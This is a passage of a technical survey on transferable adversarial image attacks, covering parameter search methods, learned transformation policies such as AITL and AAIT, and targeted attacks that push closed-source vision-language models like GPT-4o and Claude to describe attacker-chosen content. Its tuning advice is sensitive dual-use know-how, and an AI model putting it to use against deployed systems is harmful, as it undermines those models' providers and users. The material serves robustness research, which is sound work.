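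But the better end of a range may not be in the half that contains the peak. Suppose the parameter runs from 0 to 1, and success rises linearly from 40% at 0 to 90% at 0.2, then falls linearly to 50% at 1. The high end beats the low end, so the first round moves the low end to 0.5 and discards the peak. Success is 75% at 0.5 and falls above that, so every later round moves the high end down towards 0.5. The search ends there, with success 15 percentage points below the peak.

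The rule works if the curve is symmetric, because the better end is then nearer the peak. A curve that rises and then falls is not necessarily symmetric. Liang and Pun recommend a few extra grid steps after the bisection to handle fluctuations, but steps around 0.5 would not reach a peak at 0.2.

The printed algorithm also returns the low end of the final interval. If the last comparison favours the high end, the returned value is a midpoint that the attacker has never scored. By then the interval is about one grid step wide, so the error is usually small. More importantly, all the re-tuned values in the study came from the ordinary grid search, with BSR tuned one parameter at a time. The success rates below therefore support tuning on validation models but don't test bisection.

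### Ternary search and noise

Ternary search avoids the problem by comparing two points inside the range. The attacker scores the settings one third and two thirds of the way along and discards the outer third next to the worse one. For example, if the left point scores lower than the right point, the left third cannot contain the peak, because success would then fall between the two points instead of rising.

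On the same example curve, the first two points, 0.33 and 0.67, give success rates of 83.3% and 66.7%, so the attacker discards everything above 0.67. The next two, 0.22 and 0.44, give 88.9% and 77.8%, so he discards everything above 0.44. The third pair, 0.15 and 0.30, gives 77.0% and 85.2%, so he discards everything below 0.15. The remaining range, from 0.15 to 0.44, still contains the peak.

This reliability takes more runs. Each round tests two new settings and keeps two thirds of the range, so narrowing a range to one part in 21 takes about 16 runs, only slightly fewer than the full grid. Golden-section search reduces the total to about eight by placing the two points so that the next round can reuse one. With the seven to nine values that Liang and Pun tried for most parameters, a full grid takes only slightly more runs than either method.

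A full grid is also less affected by noise. Scores on validation models vary with the images and the random draws of the transformation. If an attacker compares two settings against one model on the same 1,000 images, and the outcomes differ on 10% of them, the standard error of the difference is about one percentage point. The attacker will then almost never pick the wrong setting if the true difference is three points, but will pick it about 31% of the time if the true difference is half a point. Averaging over eight models reduces the error, though by less than it would if each model were tested on different images.

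Such a mistake does no harm when the peak lies between the two points, because either cut keeps it. But if both points are on the same side of the peak, on a long shallow slope, the mistake discards the third that contains the peak, and no later round can recover it. The attacker can guard against this by repeating close comparisons with another random seed, or by keeping both outer thirds until the difference is larger than the noise. With a grid, the attacker can also check whether the values next to the best one score well too.

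Ternary search is reliable only when the curve has a single peak, and some curves have more than one even without noise. In the resizing results on CIFAR-10, for example, success fell, recovered and fell again. A coarse grid followed by a finer one around the best value requires fewer assumptions and is probably better for one or two parameters.

Bayesian optimisation can be used when there are several parameters to tune. It fits a statistical model to the scores of the settings tried so far, then uses the model's predictions and their uncertainty to choose the next setting. *ViT-EnsembleAttack* (2025) uses it to set the parameters of three changes to vision transformers, such as dropping attention heads. These changes are made to the surrogate model instead of the image, but the search problem is the same.

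### Re-tuned settings for four attacks

Liang and Pun re-tuned Admix, frequency noise (SSA), BSR and STM, which mixes the image with a version repainted in another style. The table gives the setting that did best on the validation models at each number of iterations. For Admix this is the weight of the added picture, for SSA the spread of the random mask, and for STM the upper limit on added noise. The BSR entries give the number of blocks along each side and the largest rotation angle in degrees. The official 24 degrees is roughly the full width of a range from −0.2 to 0.2 radians, so it is probably the same default as the 0.2 radians mentioned earlier.

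| Attack | Surrogate | Official | 2 | 10 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admix | ResNet-50 | 0.20 | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| Admix | ViT-S/16 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| SSA | ResNet-50 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| SSA | ViT-S/16 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| STM | ResNet-50 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| STM | ViT-S/16 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 3.2 | 2.8 |
| BSR | ResNet-50 | 2, 24 | 3, 20 | 3, 40 | 3, 60 | 4, 60 |
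| BSR | ViT-S/16 | 2, 24 | 2, 20 | 2, 20 | 2, 40 | 2, 20 |

The official Admix weight of 0.20 looks much too low. In every untargeted case, the best weight on the validation models was at least 0.30, and with ResNet-50 at 50 iterations it was the largest one tried. But for BSR with ViT-S/16, the official settings were almost right. The smallest angle on the grid was 20 degrees, so a smaller one might have done better.

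The next table shows the results of these changes on the test models. The success rates are for 100 iterations. The last column is the average gain over the four run lengths, calculated from the published results.

| Attack | Surrogate | Official setting | Re-tuned setting | Average gain, four run lengths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admix | ResNet-50 | 55.8% | 59.1% | +3.5 |
| Admix | ViT-S/16 | 55.5% | 58.6% | +2.0 |
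| SSA | ResNet-50 | 78.0% | 80.2% | +0.5 |
| SSA | ViT-S/16 | 67.7% | 65.9% | −0.9 |
| STM | ResNet-50 | 82.2% | 80.8% | −0.5 |
| STM | ViT-S/16 | 76.1% | 77.4% | 0.0 |
| BSR | ResNet-50 | 87.5% | 90.7% | +2.1 |
| BSR | ViT-S/16 | 91.8% | 92.0% | +0.2 |

Across all 32 comparisons, re-tuning raised average success on the test models by about 0.9 points. Admix and BSR account for all of this gain, and several gains on the validation models became losses on the test models. Every run used the same random seed, so differences of a few tenths of a point mean little.

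The most useful result is for BSR with ResNet-50 at 100 iterations. Moving from 2 blocks and 24 degrees to 4 blocks and 60 degrees raised success from 87.5% to 90.7%, which removes about a quarter of the failures. The new setting splits the image into 16 pieces instead of 4 and lets each rotate much further. It uses the same number of gradients, so the stronger attack needs no extra computation once the attacker has found the setting.

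Choosing a good transformation matters far more than tuning a poor one. At 100 iterations on ResNet-50, Admix with its best weight is 28 points behind BSR with official settings. Running BSR for 100 iterations instead of 10, without re-tuning, adds 5.7 points, which is also more than re-tuning adds. An attacker with limited time should probably choose the transformation and the number of iterations first, and tune the range last.

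### Several surrogates and defended targets

Liang and Pun also tuned the attacks at 100 iterations for two groups of surrogates: ResNets with 18, 34 and 50 layers, and three vision transformers.

| Attack | Best setting, three ResNets | Test gain | Best setting, three transformers | Test gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admix | 0.38 | +1.8 | 0.50 | +3.0 |
| SSA | 0.3 | +0.2 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| STM | 1.6 | +0.8 | 2.0 | 0.0 |
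| BSR | 2, 20 | +0.2 | 2, 20 | +0.3 |

Apart from Admix, no attack gained as much as a percentage point from tuning. In two cases the official setting was already the best. All four settings for the three ResNets are weaker than the best ones for ResNet-50 alone, probably because the other two networks already supply some of the variety that a single surrogate has to get from strong transformations. Success rates were also high before tuning, with BSR's official settings reaching 92.5% using the three ResNets as surrogates and 96.1% using the three transformers.

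The researchers tested the settings tuned at 100 iterations against eight recent adversarially trained models. None of the validation models was defended in this way. At 100 iterations, re-tuning raised the average success rate for every attack and surrogate, by between 0.1 and 2.2 points and by about one point overall. Liang and Pun call this increase substantial, but the best attack still succeeded on only 24.1% of images, and many of those may be images that the defended models get wrong without any attack.

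STM gained the most on defended models, 2.1 points with ResNet-50 and 2.2 with ViT-S/16, although its ResNet-50 setting had lowered success on the ordinary test models. The best setting for ordinary models is therefore not always the best for defended ones, and an attacker can't use an average over ordinary validation models to decide whether to raise or lower a parameter for defended models.

### Searching over combinations

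An attacker choosing which transformations to include cannot use bisection, because the options have no natural order. In *The Ultimate Combo*, Yun, Weingarten and colleagues (2023) searched over combinations of techniques normally applied to training images, such as greyscale conversion, sharpening and masking out a rectangle. They applied each technique to its own copy of the image, because the number of copies then grows linearly. Applying the techniques one after another multiplies the copies and can distort the image badly.

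The researchers tried all $2^7=128$ combinations of the seven candidate techniques on Inception v3. Adding a technique usually raised average success or left it unchanged, but sharpening and style transfer were the main exceptions. The best combination used every technique except style transfer.

There are about 280 trillion possible combinations of 48 techniques, so they used a genetic search. It starts with 20 random combinations, mixes pairs of them, favouring the most successful as parents, and randomly adds or removes techniques. On the smaller problem, two generations were enough to find combinations more than 99% as successful as the best. On the full list, the search selected a combination of 33 techniques.

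Averaged over all surrogates, the 33-technique combination succeeded on 92.6% of images against ordinary models and 91.8% against adversarially trained ones, compared with 85.0% and 82.5% for the best older attacks. The search explains only part of the improvement. Each technique had a 55% chance of being included in a starting combination, so a random one would contain about 26 of the 48, and adding techniques usually helped regardless of the search. Comparing the result with random combinations of 33 would show how much the choice of techniques contributed.

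The researchers scored every combination by its success on the same ImageNet models they later reported as targets, so those figures are validation results by the definition used here. However, Yun and colleagues found the same ranking for the smaller combination with other networks on CIFAR-10, which is some evidence that the ranking carries over.

### AutoMA and its reward

The searches described so far produce a single setting for all images. Two learned methods instead choose transformations for each image separately. AutoMA, a 2021 attack, uses reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a reward for each and becomes more likely to repeat those with high rewards. Here, an action is choosing one of ten kinds of transformation.

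According to Yuan and colleagues, who use AutoMA as a baseline, its reward is not differentiable, so ordinary backpropagation cannot improve the choices. AutoMA uses proximal policy optimisation instead. If $\pi(o\mid x)$ is the probability of choosing transformation $o$ for image $x$, this method maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\min\big(\rho A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,1-c,1+c)\,A\big)\big],\qquad \rho=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{new}}(o\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(o\mid x)}.$$

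$A$ is the reward minus the predicted reward, and $\mathrm{clip}$ keeps the ratio ρ within the two limits. Suppose AutoMA sampled rotation with probability 0.10 and the reward was unusually high. With the common value of $c=0.2$, the objective stops improving once that probability reaches 0.12, which limits how much one lucky result can change the policy.

How strong AutoMA's success rates are as evidence depends on which models supplied the reward. If the same models were used in its published tests, the success rates are validation results, like those of Yun and colleagues. Yuan and colleagues quote AutoMA's success rates from its original paper and do not identify the models that supplied the reward, so we can't tell from their comparison whether the two sets of models were the same.

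### AITL

For their own method, Yuan and colleagues list every model involved. They call it the adaptive image transformation learner (AITL). It replaces trial and reward with a network that predicts how well a combination of four transformations will work on a given image. One training step goes as follows:

1. Draw an image and four operations at random from a pool of 20.
2. Craft an adversarial example on MobileNet v2, a small convolutional network, applying the four operations at each iteration.
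3. Test the example on ten other models and record the fraction $q$ that it fools.
4. Train the network to predict $q$ from the image and the operations.

Nine of the ten models are ordinary convolutional networks, including ResNet-50, DenseNet-201 and VGG-19. The tenth is an adversarially trained Inception v3. If an example fools seven of the ten, $q$ is 0.7.

The network also has to turn the list of operations into a vector of continuous numbers, $h$, and recover the list from it. Its training loss is

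$$L=-\sum_{i=1}^{4}\log r_i+|p-q|,$$

where $p$ is the predicted success and $r_i$ is the probability that the network gives to the correct operation when it recovers position $i$. The vector makes the choice differentiable. To attack a new image, the attacker draws four operations at random, converts them to $h$, takes one gradient step that raises the prediction,

$$h'=h+\gamma\,\nabla_h p,\qquad \gamma=15,$$

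and converts $h'$ back into four operations. He does this five times, to get five combinations for the five copies, and uses them at all ten iterations.

AITL therefore chooses transformations based on the clean image, before the attack begins. Unlike the rules based on the surrogate's loss, it does not respond to weaknesses in the developing perturbation. AITL also learns only which kinds of transformation to combine. Yuan and colleagues set the parameter ranges by hand, for example −30 to 30 degrees for rotation, and took the resizing range from the earlier random resizing attack.

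The researchers separated training from testing more strictly than Liang and Pun did. The test used a different set of 1,000 images, surrogates other than MobileNet v2, and targets outside the training group. The two are still not fully separate, because the adversarially trained Inception v3 used in training is closely related to two of the defended targets. The table shows results for the six targets that have AutoMA scores, with Inception v3 as the surrogate. Every method except momentum uses five copies.

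| Target | Momentum | Random selection | AutoMA | AITL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v4 | 52.2% | 94.0% | 91.2% | 95.8% |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | 50.6% | 92.0% | 91.0% | 94.1% |
| ResNet v2-101 | 37.4% | 79.7% | 82.5% | 88.8% |
| Defended Inception v3, first version | 15.6% | 49.8% | 49.2% | 69.9% |
| Defended Inception v3, second version | 15.2% | 46.7% | 49.0% | 65.8% |
| Defended Inception-ResNet v2 | 6.4% | 24.5% | 29.1% | 43.4% |

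AutoMA averages 65.3% on these targets, barely above the 64.5% for random selection. The comparison is unfair to AutoMA, which applies one transformation per copy, while random selection combines several. Still, a learned policy that only matches random draws from a larger pool is unattractive. AITL averages 76.3%, and 71.9% when it combines only two operations, so its lead over AutoMA is not entirely due to longer combinations.

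When the two attacks include translation, AITL's average lead on the three defended models falls from 17.3 points to 5.5. As with Liang and Pun's settings, learned selection gained less when the attack used several surrogates. Over 11 defended targets, AITL led random selection by 16 points with Inception v3 as the only surrogate and by 9 with four surrogates together.

The comparison with random selection shows that the predictor learned something about transfer, but not that the choice needs to differ between images. Perhaps a few combinations work well for nearly all images. Giving each image the combinations that AITL chose for another image would test this. If the attacks succeeded just as often, one fixed list chosen on the same ten models would be enough.

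In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, AITL has an average success rate of 68.1%, compared with 74.0% for BSR, which involves no learning. DEM, which averages copies resized by different factors, matches AITL. Even against MobileNet v2, the architecture used to craft AITL's training examples, BSR succeeds 95.6% of the time and AITL 84.9%. Part of the difference may come from the number of copies, since BSR normally uses 20. In AITL's own study, its average success rate over the 11 defended targets rose from 61.0% with five copies to 71.3% with 15.

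### What learned selection costs

Yuan and colleagues say that AITL adds negligible computation to an attack, because the predictor is small and runs only once, before the first iteration. They publish no timings for AITL or AutoMA, but their settings allow a rough estimate of the computation used in training. Ten passes over 1,000 images make 10,000 training attacks. At ten gradients per attack, these take 100,000 gradients on MobileNet v2 in total, plus 100,000 forward passes on the ten other models. By comparison, running the 17 BSR settings on 1,000 images, with ten iterations and 20 copies, takes 3.4 million gradients.

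By this count, training AITL takes less computation than a one-at-a-time grid, because it never runs a full set of images for each candidate. But it gathers little information about the possible sequences. Four positions and 20 operations give 160,000 sequences, and training tries at most 10,000 of them, mostly on a single image each. AutoMA uses reinforcement learning, which also has to run an attack to compute each reward, so the computation it needs for training depends on how many choices it tries before the policy converges.

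*AutoAugment Input Transformation for Highly Transferable Targeted Attacks* (2023) borrows a faster search from model training, in which backpropagation updates the policy directly.

### When an attacker would have validation models

For ordinary photographs, it is fair to assume that an attacker has validation models. Anyone can download dozens of trained ImageNet classifiers, so an attacker who has found one surrogate can find eight more. The labelled images he needs are just as easy to get. The assumption is much less plausible when the target is a private classifier, such as one that sorts defects on a production line. An attacker who had to collect data and train his own surrogate would have to train the validation models too, and models that share his data and training method may resemble each other more than they resemble the target.

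An attacker with white-box access to the validation models could also use them as extra surrogates, and this may be better than tuning on them. In Liang and Pun's results at 100 iterations, BSR reached 90.7% with ResNet-50 as the surrogate and parameters tuned on eight other models, and 92.5% with three ResNets as surrogates and the official settings. Using three surrogates takes about three times as much computation for every image, whereas the attacker only has to tune once. Tuning therefore makes most sense when the attacker has many images to process or can only query the other models.

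The validation models must also not reveal information that the attacker would lack. If the target is a fine-tuned version of a public network and the attacker knows which one, he can reasonably validate on that network. If he doesn't know, including it gives him a hint about the target, and the measured success rate will be higher than a real attack would achieve. A company testing its own model can tune directly on the target to look for the worst case, but it should then report the result as an attack by someone with access to the model.

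The mix of validation models should reflect what the attacker believes about the target. The formula at the start of this section weights the models equally, although the best range can differ widely between targets. An attacker who expects a transformer can give transformers more weight, and one who expects a defended model can include an adversarially trained network, as Yuan and colleagues did.

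## Targeted attacks and vision-language models

Almost all the tuning results so far come from untargeted attacks. A classifier outputs the class with the highest logit, so an untargeted attack on an image of class $y$ succeeds as soon as any wrong class overtakes $y$. A targeted attack needs the chosen class $y^*$ to beat every other class:

$$\text{untargeted: } z_k>z_y \text{ for some } k\ne y,\qquad \text{targeted: } z_{y^*}>z_k \text{ for all } k\ne y^*.$$

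With 1,000 classes, an untargeted attack succeeds if any of the 999 wrong classes gets a higher logit than the true class, but a targeted attack must raise the target class's logit above all 999 others. Suppose an attacker wants a model to label a cat picture "truck", and the perturbation lowers the logit for cat from 9 to 4 and raises the one for truck from 0 to 5. If the logit for lynx is 6, the model labels the picture "lynx", which counts as an untargeted success but a targeted failure. Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, similarly argue that the perturbation has to convey the chosen content to quite different models, not merely cause an error.

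The best transformations may also differ for targeted attacks. An untargeted attack can succeed by removing evidence for the true class, while a targeted attack must add evidence for another class within the same perturbation budget. Strong noise or heavy mixing with another image could keep the surrogate from detecting this faint evidence, so weaker settings might work better. But targeted attacks usually run for hundreds of iterations, and stronger settings tended to work better in long untargeted runs.

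The loss matters too because, with cross-entropy, copies for which the surrogate already gives the chosen label a high probability add almost nothing to the average gradient, as explained in the section on lowest-loss selection. The attacks compared in *AutoAugment Input Transformation for Highly Transferable Targeted Attacks* all use the logit loss, $J=-z_{y^*}$, instead. Its gradient with respect to the chosen label's logit always has size 1, whatever that label's probability.

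### Re-tuning for one target label

Liang and Pun tuned their four attacks for 200 targeted iterations, with ImageNet label 100 as the target for every image. They used the same validation and test models as in their untargeted experiments. BSR entries again list the number of blocks per side, then the largest angle.

| Attack | Surrogate | Best untargeted setting, 100 iterations | Best targeted setting, 200 iterations | Targeted success, official setting | Targeted success, re-tuned |
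|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admix | ResNet-50 | 0.48 | 0.36 | 2.0% | 2.8% |
| Admix | ViT-S/16 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 1.6% | 2.2% |
| SSA | ResNet-50 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 6.4% | 6.4% |
| SSA | ViT-S/16 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 2.3% | 2.4% |
| STM | ResNet-50 | 2.8 | 1.6 | 12.3% | 12.6% |
| STM | ViT-S/16 | 2.8 | 2.4 | 5.0% | 5.4% |
| BSR | ResNet-50 | 4, 60 | 5, 40 | 20.2% | 34.1% |
| BSR | ViT-S/16 | 2, 20 | 4, 20 | 17.4% | 19.9% |

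In the targeted attacks, frequency noise (SSA) and STM worked best at weaker settings than in the untargeted attacks. Admix did so only with ResNet-50. The weaker settings are probably not due to the targeted runs being twice as long, since longer runs would more likely favor stronger settings.

BSR's best settings used more blocks with both surrogates but a smaller angle with ResNet-50, so only the block count was stronger in both cases. Five blocks along each side make 25 pieces, compared with four at the official setting. Shuffling leaves the content of each piece intact, so it may push the attacker to place features of the chosen class in many parts of the image. Liang and Pun did not test this explanation.

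With ResNet-50, re-tuning BSR raised average targeted success by 13.9 points, compared with 3.2 points for the untargeted attack at 100 iterations. The untargeted attack started at 87.5% and had less room to improve, but re-tuning also raised its odds of success by a smaller factor, about 1.4 compared with 2.0 for the targeted attack. Targeted success improved on all eight test models. It rose from 15.7% to 49.8% on VGG-19 and from 42.3% to 69.4% on RegNet-X, and these two models account for more than half of the total gain. The average gain on the other six was 8.3 points.

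These results all concern one target label. Testing on separate models shows that the setting carries over to those models, but not that it would work for another label. Using 25 small pieces might suit an object that a classifier recognises from a patch of texture, but not one that it recognises by its overall shape. More images would not resolve this, because they would all have the same target label. A better experiment would tune the setting on several dozen labels and test it on different ones. Until someone runs it, the 13.9-point difference is good evidence that default settings can be far from the best for a targeted attack, but weak evidence for using five blocks in general.

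### Searching for a targeted policy

AutoAugment Input Transformation (AAIT) replaces hand-set transformations with a policy that the attacker learns before crafting any examples. The policy contains ten sub-policies, each a sequence of two operations with their own probabilities and magnitudes. The operations are shearing and translation along either axis, rotation, and flipping.

The researchers left out colour changes after a preliminary test with ResNet-50 as the surrogate. The baseline combined random resizing, translation and momentum. Adding geometric operations raised targeted success from 72.6% to 91.5% on DenseNet-121 and from 9.7% to 59.5% on Inception v3. Adding colour operations to the baseline instead lowered success to 67.2% on DenseNet-121 but raised it to 15.0% on Inception v3. The colour set included severe changes such as inverting every pixel, so the test gives little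 evidence about mild ones.

To learn the policy, the attacker splits a batch of clean images into two groups, $A$ and $B$, and transforms the first to get $A'$. Backpropagation then adjusts the probabilities $p$ and magnitudes $\mu$ to minimise

$$D(A',B)+\eta\Big(\mathbb{E}_{A'}\big[J(f(x),y^*)\big]+\mathbb{E}_{B}\big[J(f(x),y^*)\big]\Big),\qquad \eta=0.3.$$

$D$ is the Wasserstein distance, which measures the least total change needed to turn one collection of images into another, so the first term keeps transformed images realistic. The loss on $A'$ favours transformations that move the surrogate's prediction towards the chosen label. The loss on $B$ involves only untransformed images, so it doesn't depend on the policy and cannot affect the search.

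AAIT favours transformations that give a low loss for the chosen label, so the surrogate is already closer to predicting that label. In this way it resembles the highest-loss rule in untargeted attacks. The case for this objective is that stronger combinations of older transformations also gave the chosen class a higher logit. But the comparison covered only a few methods, and the stronger combinations also averaged more copies, which could have raised success independently.

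The main experiment used 1,000 images, 300 iterations and a perturbation budget of 16/255. Each image had its own target label, so the results do not depend on a single target. The table gives average targeted success rates. The averages for convolutional models, calculated from the published results, exclude the surrogate, which the paper's own averages include. ODI is a hand-designed attack that projects the image onto the surfaces of 3D objects. The other attacks are additions to the baseline.

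| Attack | DenseNet-121 to nine convolutional models | DenseNet-121 to five transformers | Inception v3 to nine convolutional models | Inception v3 to five transformers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 19.0% | 1.0% | 2.9% | 0.1% |
| With SIM | 26.8% | 3.0% | 7.0% | 1.0% |
| With Admix | 30.1% | 4.0% | 8.9% | 1.4% |
| With ODI | 53.4% | 15.5% | 23.2% | 5.8% |
| With AAIT | 60.4% | 20.3% | 29.1% | 8.0% |

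AAIT and SIM both average five copies, so the number of copies can't explain the large gap between them. On CIFAR-10, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate, AAIT averages 86.3% on the eight other targets and ODI averages 81.9%. The exception is an ensemble trained so that its members have different weaknesses, where ODI leads by 47.8% to 42.7%.

The study does not compare the learned policy with random draws from the same geometric operations, so the gains over SIM and Admix may come mostly from using shears and rotations instead of darkening and mixing. The researchers also chose $\eta$ and the number of copies based on attack success against some of the target models they report results for. They ran Admix at its default weight of 0.2, well below the 0.36 and 0.42 that worked best in Liang and Pun's targeted test, though re-tuning the weight in that test gained less than a point.

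### Vision-language models and crop size

A vision-language model takes an image and a text prompt and answers in text, so the attacker has no fixed list of labels to aim at. Instead, he picks a second image, $x^*$, that shows the content he wants the model to describe. He then alters the original image so that publicly available image encoders, networks that turn a picture into a vector, give the two images similar vectors:

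$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\ \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\cos\big(f_m(\mathcal{T}(x+\delta;\theta)),\,f_m(x^*)\big).$$

Here $\delta$ is the perturbation and $f_1,\dots,f_M$ are the surrogate encoders. The transformation $\mathcal{T}$ has the same role as before.

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*, used a random crop, enlarged to the original size, at each of 300 iterations. They compared four ranges of crop size on 100 images:

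| Share of the image in each crop | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 | Claude 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–40% | 57% | 63% | 0% |
| 10–90% | 90% | 81% | 12% |
| 50–90% | 95% | 85% | 22% |
| 50–100% | 95% | 78% | 26% |

Small crops did much worse on all three models. With 100 images, the standard error at a success rate of 80% is about 4 points, so the test can't distinguish between the last two ranges.

Li and colleagues argue that successive crops should overlap to build up consistent content, but should also differ enough to add detail. If two crops cover shares $a$ and $b$ of an image, they have at least $a+b-1$ of it in common. Two crops of 70% therefore share at least 40% of the image, while two crops of 25% may share nothing. However, *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) reports that even heavily overlapping crops can produce nearly orthogonal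 gradients, with a cosine close to 0. The paper's attack therefore adds a step to recover gradients that are consistent across crops.

Using no crops gave the highest similarity between the two images on the surrogate encoders but the lowest success on the commercial models. An attacker who picked the crop range by surrogate similarity would therefore have made the worst choice. Rotation and translation, which also push part of the image out of the frame, worked fairly well in place of cropping, while random colour changes did much worse.

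### Brightness, colour and iteration count

Brightness and colour changes worked well in the October 2026 study by Jia and colleagues. Their attack averages five copies with different brightness levels and random shifts in colour balance. On six commercial models and 100 image pairs, mean success was 67.5% without these changes, 81.8% with Admix and 85.5% with the brightness and colour changes. This may not conflict with the earlier colour results, because Li and colleagues used colour changes in place of cropping, whereas Jia and colleagues appear to apply them on top of spatial changes.

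Admix also used five copies and achieved 14.3 of the 18 points gained, so the choice of brightness and colour accounts for a small part of the improvement. The study doesn't report how success varies with the range of brightness or colour, so it provides evidence about the kind of transformation but doesn't show which strength works best.

Mean success on the six models rose from 69.5% at 100 iterations to 85.5% at 300, fell to 82.5% at 400 and recovered to 84.5% at 500. The initial 16-point gain is too large to dismiss as noise and appeared on every model. Li and colleagues also found that 200 extra iterations improved results on two commercial models by about 10%.

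The later fall in success is less certain. It occurred on all six models between 300 and 400 iterations, but each model received the same 100 adversarial images, so the six results are not independent. The partial recovery at 500 suggests a plateau more than steady overfitting. Jia and colleagues kept the step size at 1/255, whereas Liang and Pun made each step smaller as they added iterations. With a fixed step, the sign update moves pixels by the full amount until the end, so success may depend partly on when the run stops.

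The 100 pairs seem to have been unusually easy. On 1,000 pairs, the same attack at 300 iterations had an average success rate of 75.0% on the same six models, 10.5 points lower than on the 100 pairs. Two rival attacks also scored about 10 points lower on the larger set, so tuning on the 100 pairs probably does not explain the gap. Comparisons within the small set are still useful, but its success rates are too high to quote as general estimates.

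Jia and colleagues chose several other settings based on the attack's success on those six models. They later tested the attack on five newer commercial models that they had not used for tuning. Its average success rate was 66.7%, compared with 45.2% for the strongest rival. That lead of 21.5 percentage points is larger than the 16.1-point lead on the original six models, so the advantage does not seem to depend on tuning to particular targets.

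### What counts as success

A vision-language model's description can partly match the attacker's aim, whereas a classifier either outputs the chosen label or does not. In most of these studies, the target model describes both the adversarial image and the image that shows the desired content. Another language model, GPT-4o, then rates the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1, and the attack counts as successful if the score passes a threshold.

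Li and colleagues set that threshold at 0.3. Their instructions to the judge describe scores from 0.3 to 0.5 as "related but not highly similar", and scores from 0.5 to 0.7 as the same subject with a different perspective or missing details. They also reported how success on 1,000 images changes with the threshold:

| Threshold | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 | Claude 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 86.8% | 76.3% | 19.4% |
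| 0.5 | 61.4% | 44.4% | 5.5% |
| 0.7 | 39.9% | 28.4% | 3.1% |
| 0.9 | 5.6% | 2.2% | 0.5% |

The threshold can change which attack ranks first. On Claude 3.5, AnyAttack, an older method, leads with 21.1% against 19.4% at 0.3 but trails with 4.6% against 5.5% at 0.5. The rates at 0.4 and 0.5 are identical, as are those at 0.6 and 0.7, so the judge's scores seem to cluster at a few round numbers. Results may therefore depend on whether a study requires a score of at least 0.5, as Jia and colleagues do, or above 0.5, as *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) does.

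Stricter thresholds also reduce success sharply in other tests. *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026) re-ran Li and colleagues' attack on newer closed-source models. Success rates ranged from 2.1% to 22.4% at a threshold of 0.8, and from 0.2% to 6.4% at 0.9.

Chance similarity probably doesn't inflate the success rates at looser thresholds by much. The weakest older attacks succeeded on at most 2% of images at a threshold of 0.3 in Li and colleagues' main comparison, and on about 0.1% at 0.5 in Jia and colleagues' study. The low threshold mostly adds partial successes. Li and colleagues also listed several keywords for each desired image and looked for them in GPT-4o's descriptions. At least one keyword appeared in 82% of cases, but all of them in only 13%.

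Success rates from different dates are also hard to compare, because providers update commercial models. A parameter study is more reliable if it tests every setting on the same image pairs within a short period and reports the average similarity score as well as the success rate. A setting that raises the similarity scores of many descriptions from 0.45 to 0.55 would greatly increase the success rate at a threshold of 0.5 but hardly change the average.

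## Checking for overfitting and unfair comparisons

An attack can overfit when the attacker crafts the perturbation, selects transformations using the surrogate's loss, or tunes parameters on validation models.

| What overfits | Sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The perturbation, to the surrogate | Success stays near 100% on the surrogate but stalls or falls on other models | Vary the inputs or the surrogate during the attack |
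| The selection rule, to the surrogate's loss | The rule raises loss or success on the surrogate but does no better than random selection on other models | Weaken the rule or return to random selection |
| The tuned setting, to the validation models | A gain on the validation models disappears on the test models | Use more varied validation models, and keep the default unless the gain is clear |

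An attack that avoids all three can still look better than it is if its rivals ran with fewer gradients or a smaller budget.

### Perturbations that depend on a few parameters

Since most attacks fool the intact surrogate almost every time, a better test for overfitting is to damage the surrogate slightly and check whether the examples still fool it. Su, Li and colleagues (2025), in *RaPA*, did this with targeted examples crafted on ResNet-50. For each example, they estimated the importance of every network parameter $w_i$ as

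$$I(w_i)=\frac{\partial^2 J(f(x^{adv}),y^*)}{\partial w_i^2}\,w_i^2.$$

This approximates, up to a factor of two, the change in loss from setting the parameter to zero. The researchers then removed the most important 0.5% of parameters and tested the example again. In the table, CFM is an attack that mixes features of clean images into the surrogate's inner layers. The last column gives average success on five vision transformers and CLIP.

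| Attack | Full surrogate | Without the top 0.5% | Other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIM | 98.2% | 16.0% | 2.3% |
| ODI | 98.9% | 19.9% | 24.8% |
| Admix | 98.1% | 29.9% | 17.1% |
| SIM | 98.7% | 31.9% | 18.4% |
| BSR | 98.5% | 36.7% | 17.7% |
| CFM | 98.0% | 51.3% | 32.2% |
| RaPA | 98.2% | 64.5% | 45.0% |

Removing the 0.5% least important parameters lowered success by at most 0.2 points, so the examples depend heavily on a small part of the network. Attacks whose examples still work after parameters are removed tend to transfer better. ODI is the exception, because its examples are almost as fragile as DIM's but transfer ten times as often. The test is therefore a useful warning sign but can't replace testing on other models.

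Part of the drop is due to the test's design, because the researchers removed the parameters that mattered most to the adversarial prediction. Removing the parameters that matter most to a correct prediction would presumably damage that prediction too. The differences between attacks are therefore more informative than the size of any one drop.

Su and colleagues' own attack, RaPA, randomly removes parameters from the surrogate before computing each gradient. With ResNet-50 it removes 5% of those in the linear and normalisation layers. If $M$ is the random mask and $q$ the probability of removing a parameter, the expected loss for small $q$ is approximately

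$$\mathbb{E}_M\big[J(f_{M\odot w}(x^{adv}),y^*)\big]\approx J(f_w(x^{adv}),y^*)+\frac{q(1-q)}{2}\sum_i I(w_i).$$

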